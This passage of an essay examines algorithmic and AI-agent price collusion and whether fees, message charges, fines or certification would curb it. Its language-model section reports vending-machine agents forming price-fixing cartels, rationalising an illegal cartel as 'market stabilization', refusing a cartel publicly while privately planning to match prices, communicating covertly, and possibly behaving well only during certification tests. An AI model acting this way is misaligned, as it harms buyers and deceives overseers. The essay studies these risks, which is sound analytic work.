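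$$a_1 \cdot \frac{e^{-\mu a_1}}{e^{-\mu a_1}+e^{-\mu a_2}}$$

The cheaper offer wins more reliably when $\mu$ is higher. If makers could choose any price, both would offer $2/\mu$, so the competitive offer is 1 at $\mu = 2$.

With a tick of 1, two makers can offer only 1 or 2. If both offer 2, each earns 1, and a maker that undercuts to 1 earns 0.88, so the high price is stable. If both offer 1, each earns 0.5, and a maker that goes up to 2 earns 0.24, so the low price is stable too. With a tick of 0.5, a maker can undercut an offer of 2 by moving to 1.5, which earns 1.10 instead of 1, so the high price is no longer stable.

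With $I$ makers and a tick of $\vartheta$, an offer $a$ is stable if

$$\frac{\vartheta I}{(I-1)(e^{\mu\vartheta}-1)} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{\vartheta I}{(I-1)(1-e^{-\mu\vartheta})}$$

The distance between the two limits is $\vartheta I/(I-1)$, which is two ticks when there are two makers. As the tick shrinks, both limits approach the competitive offer. The table applies the formula to two makers with $\mu = 2$.

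| Tick size | Prices to choose from | Stable offers | Largest excess over the competitive offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 and 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 and 1.2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 and 1.1 | 10% |

The stable price the programs reach depends on where they start. With a tick of 1, about three quarters of possible starting points led to the lower price and the rest to the higher one. Cartea and colleagues call the higher price tacit collusion, although no market maker gains by undercutting it even once. They argue that the programs still punish undercutting in a sense, because each gradually lowers its offers if the other keeps lowering its own. This is a weaker standard than requiring a threat that deters an otherwise profitable cut.

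A finer tick has two drawbacks. Programs take longer to settle when they have more prices to try, although Han points out that millions of rounds pass quickly in securities trading. The cap on excess profits also applies only to some learning methods. Cartea and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning programs often ended up above the highest stable offer, with one maker failing to respond even though it earned less than the other. A finer tick therefore reduces the damage that competent programs can do without guaranteeing low prices from incompetent ones.

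A coarse tick is a friction because it prevents small price cuts, and it protects high prices for much the same reason that a cost of changing prices does. The switch to one-cent ticks after the Nasdaq case removed a friction, and the results of these models support that choice over adding a new one.

### Traders who hold back

Programs can also collude without posting prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know what an asset is worth before others do. When they buy an undervalued asset, the price rises and their profit per unit shrinks. They can collude by trading less on what they know. If all of them buy less, the price stays further from the true value and together they earn more.

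The other participants are noise traders, a market maker who sets the price after seeing total demand, and investors who pay little attention to news. The speculators are Q-learning programs that can see the last price and the asset's last true value, but not one another's trades. In a wide range of settings, they earned more than competing speculators would, and they did so in two ways.

When there was little noise trading and many inattentive investors, the programs learned to punish each other for trading too much. If a large price move relative to the asset's value suggested that someone had done so, they all traded aggressively for a while. This stopped working when noise trading was heavy, because prices no longer revealed whether anyone had traded too much. The programs still earned high profits because they had wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading.

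Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while aggressive trading earns 16 or −4 with equal probability, or 6 on average. A program with a learning rate of 0.2 that ignores future profits starts with a correct estimate of 6 for aggressive trading. After one loss, the estimate falls to 4.0, below 5, so the program switches to cautious trading and is unlikely to switch back. After one gain, it rises to 8.0, so the program keeps trading aggressively and further results can correct the estimate. Bad luck is therefore more likely than good luck to cause a lasting error. If every program underestimates aggressive trading in this way, prices move less and all of them profit.

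| Change in the market | Collusion through punishment | High profits through biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise trading | Increases | Decreases |
| Fewer speculators | Increases | Increases |
| More patient programs | Increases | Hardly changes |

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the financial author Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. His objection fits the legal meaning of the word better than the economic one. Under the economic meaning, the first mechanism counts as collusion and the second probably does not, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others.

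All the speculators in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues say that this uniformity helps both mechanisms, though neither strictly needs it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, warns that programs built on the same model or trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but only if their mistakes are independent.

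### What a tax on trades might do

Dou and colleagues did not test a fee, and there seems to be no published simulation of a transaction tax on learning traders, but their results help predict its effects. Advocates of such taxes hope to drive out noise traders. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, less noise strengthened collusion through punishment and weakened collusion through biased learning, so a tax could help or harm depending on which mechanism was at work. If it also drove out some speculators, both kinds of collusion would get stronger.

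A tax also makes speculators trade less, as collusion does. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $10 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units and the price rises by $6.67. If they collude, each buys 2.5 units and the price rises by $5. A tax of $2.50 a unit makes competing speculators buy 2.5 units each, which leaves the price $5 below the asset's value, just as collusion does.

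The tax doesn't deter a cartel in this example either. It reduces the profits from colluding, cheating and competing by the same proportion, so the patience threshold stays at about 0.53. The example holds the price response fixed, whereas the market maker in the simulation would adjust it to the new pattern of trading.

### Two sellers with the same deadline

A separate group of studies looks at two funds that each have to sell a large holding by a deadline. Every sale pushes the price down, so each fund wants to sell first. If both hurry, both get worse prices. Together they do best by selling equal amounts in every period, which makes buyers pay slightly more.

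Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, trained two programs on this problem and found that the programs sold at close to the cooperative pace. The researchers describe this outcome as possibly compatible with tacit collusion. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, changed the design so that the programs chose their trades simultaneously and no longer experimented around the cooperative schedule. Experimenting around that schedule could have biased the search toward it.

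In the simulated market, each program has 100 shares to sell over ten periods, starting at a price of 10. In the competitive benchmark, a program sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last, and the falling price costs it about 13.7 of the 1,000 its shares were worth at the starting price. If the programs cooperate fully, each sells ten shares per period and the cost falls to 13.0. This saves about 5% of the selling cost, or less than 0.1% of the holding's value.

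How closely the programs cooperated depended on their memory. Programs that fixed their whole schedule in advance reached the competitive benchmark, and those given the current price stayed near that benchmark. When programs could also use past prices and their own past trades, many pairs sold more slowly, and their costs were between the competitive and cooperative levels. Longer training did not make them fully cooperative.

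To test whether punishment kept selling slow, Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten new pairs of programs with a different learning method. They forced one program in each pair to make a different first trade, which would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other program sold faster in the second to fifth periods, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. In all ten pairs, the first program lost more from this reaction than it gained from the forced trade. The program that retaliated did about as well as if it had not reacted, although it could have done better with a milder response.

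This is the best evidence of punishment in the trading simulations, but the test was narrow. The researchers had found a ten-period schedule that beat the learned one when the opponent did not react, yet they forced only its first trade. A program that planned all ten trades against the opponent's actual responses might still profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same gap in tests of pricing programs. The simulated price also had almost no random noise. Heavy noise was enough to make punishment break down in Dou and colleagues' market, so the result may not hold in a real market.

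A fee per share would not affect this kind of coordination, because each fund has to sell all its shares by the deadline and pays the same total whether it sells quickly or slowly. A flat charge per order would change the number of orders, but not necessarily the coordination. At a charge of 1.2 per order, two cooperating sellers in this market would do best with five orders of 20 shares each instead of ten orders of 10.

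A more direct approach is to penalize retaliation. Koulouris and Campajola describe a training method by Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja that penalizes a program for changing its behaviour in response to past moves and shows it examples of unpunished undercutting. In simulated price and quantity competition, the method reduced collusive outcomes and weakened retaliation. Unlike a price-change cost, the penalty applies to the response to a price cut, not to the cut itself. But a developer has to build it into the training, so a regulator would need a way to inspect firms' software, whereas an exchange can charge a fee without knowing how a trading program works.

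## Language-model agents and proposals to charge for their exchanges

The trading and pricing programs described so far learn almost entirely from their profits. An agent built on a large language model can also propose a price to a rival in plain English, write itself a plan and give reasons for what it does. It has been trained on text about markets, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that price wars are costly. Its messages also cost very little. At $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a 200-token message costs a tenth of a cent. The experiments below measured prices, profits or price-fixing agreements, not trading activity.

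### Prices without messages

In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language-model agents would raise prices without being told to. They put agents based on GPT-4 into a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had simulated, and told them only to maximize profit. Prices settled above the competitive level. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), weaker models struggled to do this, and GPT-4 managed it only when it could keep notes from one round to the next.

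Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report that Fish and her co-authors' result held up under different prompts, unequal products and random demand. Keppo and Li's team then tested whether it would also hold when the sellers differed from one another. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In every round, each agent received its unit cost, its discount factor, its own latest plan and up to 100 rounds of past prices. It answered with a price, a reason and a new plan. The agents could not send each other messages.

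A run ended once all sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. All sellers were patient, and the table shows averages over ten runs for each number of sellers. The last two columns use the logit formula given earlier, assuming the market's other settings stayed the same.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Excess, as reported | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Excess over that price |
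|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion takes longer to appear with four sellers and does not appear with five. But they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, which should be higher than the competitive price for a larger group. Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price of $2.00. Five agents never settled on a common price, but even their lowest price in the last round was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers. More sellers probably reduce collusion, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

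It is also uncertain how much of this is collusion. The researchers looked at price levels and stability, but did not force one agent to undercut to see whether the other would punish it. Some of the evidence points to collusion. Pairs of agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price, and patient agents often wrote that they kept prices up to avoid a price war. But in one run between a larger and a smaller model, the larger settled at about $1.75, while the smaller stayed near $1.80 and did not retaliate.

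Whatever the mechanism, language-model agents reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs, which would need about 2,300 years if they set one price a day. Two language-model agents needed 195 rounds, and the last 100 only confirmed that prices were stable. At one price a day, their prices would settle in about three months. A limit on how often sellers change their prices would therefore delay language-model agents far less than Q-learning programs.

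### When the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues also paired agents that differed in patience, information or design.

| Pair | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Excess over competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 159 | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
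| Language model and a trained Q-learning program | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | Not within 1,000 | $1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |

The short-sighted pair settled sooner than the patient one, so the number of rounds measures how quickly sellers agree on a price, not how quickly they collude. The two pairs with Q-learning programs never settled, so the price given for each is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round.

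Hiding one seller's prices from the other had a larger effect than theory would suggest. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller notices a rival's price cut with probability $\rho$ and then competes for good. The patience threshold becomes

$$\frac{D-C}{(D-C)+\rho\,(C-N)}$$

With the headphone shops' profits of 10, 6 and 2, the patience needed to sustain collusion is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. This threshold rises from 0.5 when the rival notices every cut to 0.8 when it notices one in four. At a patience of 0.95, the shops could still collude if each noticed only one cut in 19. In one run of the experiment, however, the agent without price data held its price at about $1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to go higher, and the rival then undercut it. Real agents may need more information to start colluding than to continue.

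A smaller test with GPT-5-mini gave more extreme prices. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. The logit formula implies that sellers at that price earn only about 7% more than under competition, even though buyers lose a great deal. The agents' pricing therefore looks at least partly like a mistake. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, barely above cost. However, each condition had only five runs, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add the instruction.

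*Collusion Risks* found that the same idea failed with another model, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, tested over 300 rounds. Telling two agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and lowered their profits, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. When the prompt also warned of penalties, the average price was $1.96. The prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. A regulator therefore can't assume that the size of a charge will determine how an agent responds, since the wording of the instructions that mention the charge may matter as much.

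### Cartels among vending machines

The clearest evidence of explicit collusion comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents run separate vending machines at the same location and can message and trade with each other. Andon Labs instructs each agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after a simulated year.

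In the February 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel. According to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, the agent recruited all three rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The four agents agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism quotes the agent's reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!"

Andon Labs also reported cartels in later tests. Its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* says that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed them too, and that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in the first five runs. In one of those runs, it first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed, a news-summary site,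 reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

NeuronFeed also describes a case in which Fable 5 refused an invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A message fee would not affect that plan, because matching a posted price requires no message.

These tests are a poor guide to how often deployed agents would form cartels, because of the instructions the agents received and the simulated setting. But the tests show that capable agents can form a cartel without anyone suggesting it, and that recognizing that cartels are illegal does not reliably stop them.

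The agreements were often short-lived. In a July 2026 test that Reece (2026) describes, the agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

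### A cent against the gain from one sale

The July test suggests how large a message fee would have to be. Suppose competition would have brought the price of a drink down to $1.60. The agreed floor of $2.15 then adds 55 cents to every bottle, so a one-cent message costs about 2% of the extra profit on the first sale. A seller who sells 1,000 bottles under the agreement gains $550.

A small fee would not screen out insincere proposals either. Suppose the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day. At the floor price, each earns $19.50 a day, but an agent that undercuts the others by a cent and takes all the customers earns $57.60. A charge may have worked as a sign of good faith in Andersson and Wengström's experiment, but a charge of a few cents could not do so here, because even an agent that planned to cheat the same day would pay it. This helps buyers, since broken truces are one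 of the few things that bring the price down.

The first seller to break from the collusive price saves buyers only one cent, so buyers gain little unless the other sellers respond with cuts of their own. Suppose each further one-cent cut wins the whole day's sales, and the sellers look only one day ahead. Without a charge, they would keep undercutting until the price reached $1.51. If each price change cost $10, they would stop at $1.62, because the next cut would bring in less than the charge.

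Agents may also buy things worth a cent or less, such as a single database query. If a query costs half a cent to answer and colluding sellers charge a full cent, they gain half a cent per sale. A flat fee of one cent per sale would matter little to someone buying a drink, but it would double the price of the query even if the seller raised the price only by the amount of the fee. A percentage fee would suit both markets better, though it would barely change the patience threshold in either.

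### What the proposals recommend

Three recent proposals for governing AI agents bear on friction, but none sets a fee or tax on agents' exchanges. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, address the agents' speed most directly in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle with one another at machine speed, and compare it to high-frequency trading. They think the extra haggling may help people with conflicting wishes reach a compromise, but they worry that better assistants will win better deals and that more frequent negotiation will widen the gap in outcomes.

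They recommend keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, so that a crash among agents does not spread. Agents might trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated overseers would monitor the market, freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold a suspicious transaction, and pass the hardest cases to people. The five formal recommendations also include open standards that let agents find each other and negotiate across platforms, which would lower the cost of interaction.

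A separate market would make a fee easier to collect, although Tomašev and colleagues do not propose a fee. Their plan includes a tamper-proof ledger of everything agents do, which would give a tax collector the central record that most agent communication lacks. A charge like Tobin's could also be applied when agent currency is exchanged for ordinary money. But that charge would miss collusion inside the market, and agents could move to an open market, as share traders moved to untaxed venues. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which builds on the proposal, recommends keeping agent markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems. It acknowledges that an agent market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every connection to that world is a possible leak.

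In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review the methods people use against cartels and look for equivalents for AI agents. Their proposals include one-shot interactions, in which agents submit their actions without seeing the others', as in a sealed-bid auction. They also propose restricting messages to a task-only format and filtering or limiting free conversation. They mention that an overseer could impose rate limits after detecting suspicious behaviour, but do not say what the limits should be.

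Sealed prices alone are unlikely to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues' agents chose their prices without seeing their rival's current choice, but prices still rose because the agents met again and could see what had happened before. Idowu and colleagues also suggest ways to address this, which are to delay or aggregate feedback about competitors, change the agents' identities and regularly bring in new participants. The evidence for restricting messages is somewhat better, at least among people, since collusion collapsed in Cooper and Kühn's experiment when players could choose only from a fixed list of messages. But sellers' agents may still be able to collude if the format lets them state a price to one another.

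Idowu and colleagues point out that agents may find other ways to coordinate, such as through the timing or order of their actions. Researchers have also shown that language models can communicate covertly. Restrictions can also hinder enforcement, because an agent that cannot speak freely may be unable to report a cartel.

Some measures act on prices instead of messages. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, a large penalty on any Q-learning platform whose price exceeded the market average brought collusion close to zero. Unlike a cost for changing prices, this penalty discourages increases but not cuts. It may do less against an established cartel, since two platforms charging the same high price are both at the average.

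The other, which Banerjee proposed in 2023, guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price if its rivals retaliate. In the headphone example, a price war reduces a shop's profit from 6 to 2, so the guarantee would have to add 4 a round until the war ended. If every agent believes the promise, they all rush to cut first and the regulator pays nothing. But agents might learn to take turns colluding and collecting the reward.

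*Collusion Risks* bases its case for certification on the difficulty of proving intent. The researchers altered the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. Its profit gain, the measure that Calvano and colleagues used, ranged from 1% to 78%. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. If written reasoning reveals so little, a regulator has to judge agents by their prices and profits.

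The paper therefore proposes that agents pass a certification test before they make decisions in real markets. The test scenarios should stay off the public internet and change often. Agents should charge close to competitive prices when they face copies of themselves, as well as known colluders and competitors. A change to the certified prompt or model would void the certificate. An agent might still recognize the test and behave well only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

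Certification would work like a standing charge, because a firm pays for it once however often its agent trades. The cost would not change the patience threshold, so any benefit would have to come from excluding agents that fail. Certification could also do harm by pushing out small sellers who can't afford it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the price was $1.51 with five sellers and $2.00 with three.

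*Collusion Risks* also tested fines. A copy of the model acted as a "warden" and fined the sellers, usually by a few percent of their profits. The profit gain was 39% with fines and 44% without, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that a charge worth a few percent of profit may do little, even when a warden aims it at collusion. The result is weak evidence about larger fines, however, and the paper cites a study by Syrnikov and colleagues in which fines helped more when firms chose quantities instead of prices.

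### Fewer messages, or fuller ones

A charge per message gives agents a reason to put more into each one. Language models can do this easily, using a single message to set a price, explain how to adjust it when costs change and specify the punishment for cheating. A charge by length would discourage such detail, but agents could still fix a price in a few words, such as "nobody below $2.15". An experiment that charged agents for their messages and tracked the prices they agreed on would show whether the charges hinder collusion or agents work around them. The closest work measures the cost of negotiating without adding a fee, and does not measure market prices.

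*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) compares agents that negotiated in ordinary English with agents that used a fixed message format.

| | English | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| Cost per turn, relative to English | 100% | 82% |
| Cost per negotiation, relative to English | 100% | 52% |
| Ended in agreement | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| Ended in impasse | 55% | 79% |
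| Reached the limit on turns | 44% | 15% |

The fixed format led to fewer and cheaper turns. Much of the saving seems to come from agents finding out sooner that they could not agree, which is useful in itself. But a regulator who used the format to limit what agents can say would also make each negotiation cheaper, which could partly offset a message fee.

*LLM-X* (2026) tested a system through which 5, 9 or 12 personal agents exchanged messages in set formats. Stricter policies made negotiations fairer and more robust, but they also increased the number of messages. Under a per-message fee, agents would therefore pay more for following stricter policies.

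Agents can also spread their messages over more senders. Milan's exchange could give each member firm a free allowance of orders because it knew its members. An AI agent's owner can copy it at almost no cost, so a free allowance for each agent would give owners a reason to create more agents. Idowu and colleagues raise the same problem for penalties, which a developer could escape by releasing a slightly altered model. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to tie an agent to a verified person, and a message fee with any free allowance would need a similar way to identify who is behind each agent.

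### What buyers would lose

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call lower transaction costs the fundamental economic promise of AI agents. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts explains much about how firms are organized. An agent can compare far more offers than a person has time for and hold many negotiations at once over several months.

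A message fee costs a buyer's agent searching for a low price more than it costs a cartel, because searching takes many messages and fixing a price may take only one. Suppose shops charge between $40 and $60 for the same headphones, with every price in that range equally likely. If the agent collects $n$ quotes, the lowest will average $40 + 20/(n+1)$ dollars. The agent should keep asking until another quote costs more than it is likely to save.

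| Cost per quote | Quotes worth collecting | Average lowest price | Total, including the quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 140 | $40.14 | $40.28 |
| 10 cents | 13 | $41.43 | $42.73 |
| $1 | 4 | $44.00 | $48.00 |

A $1 charge would cost the buyer almost $8, even if no shop changed its price. Shops would probably raise their prices as well, because fewer buyers would find the cheapest shop. The same charge would have little effect on two shops that wanted to collude.

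Charging only for messages between competing sellers would spare buyers the fee. But it would require a reliable way to establish whom each agent works for, and many firms also buy from their competitors. The vending agents, for example, sold each other stock and also fixed prices.

Platforms may introduce some charges for reasons other than preventing collusion. Messages that cost little to send cause congestion, as when agents flood employers with job applications. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for posts and limiting automated access. They cite Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and already lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages. The charges make senders pay for the burden they place on others. Shahidi and colleagues do not suggest levels for these measures or present them as a remedy for collusion. If platforms introduce them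 at different times, researchers could compare sellers' margins before and after, which would provide better evidence than current simulations.
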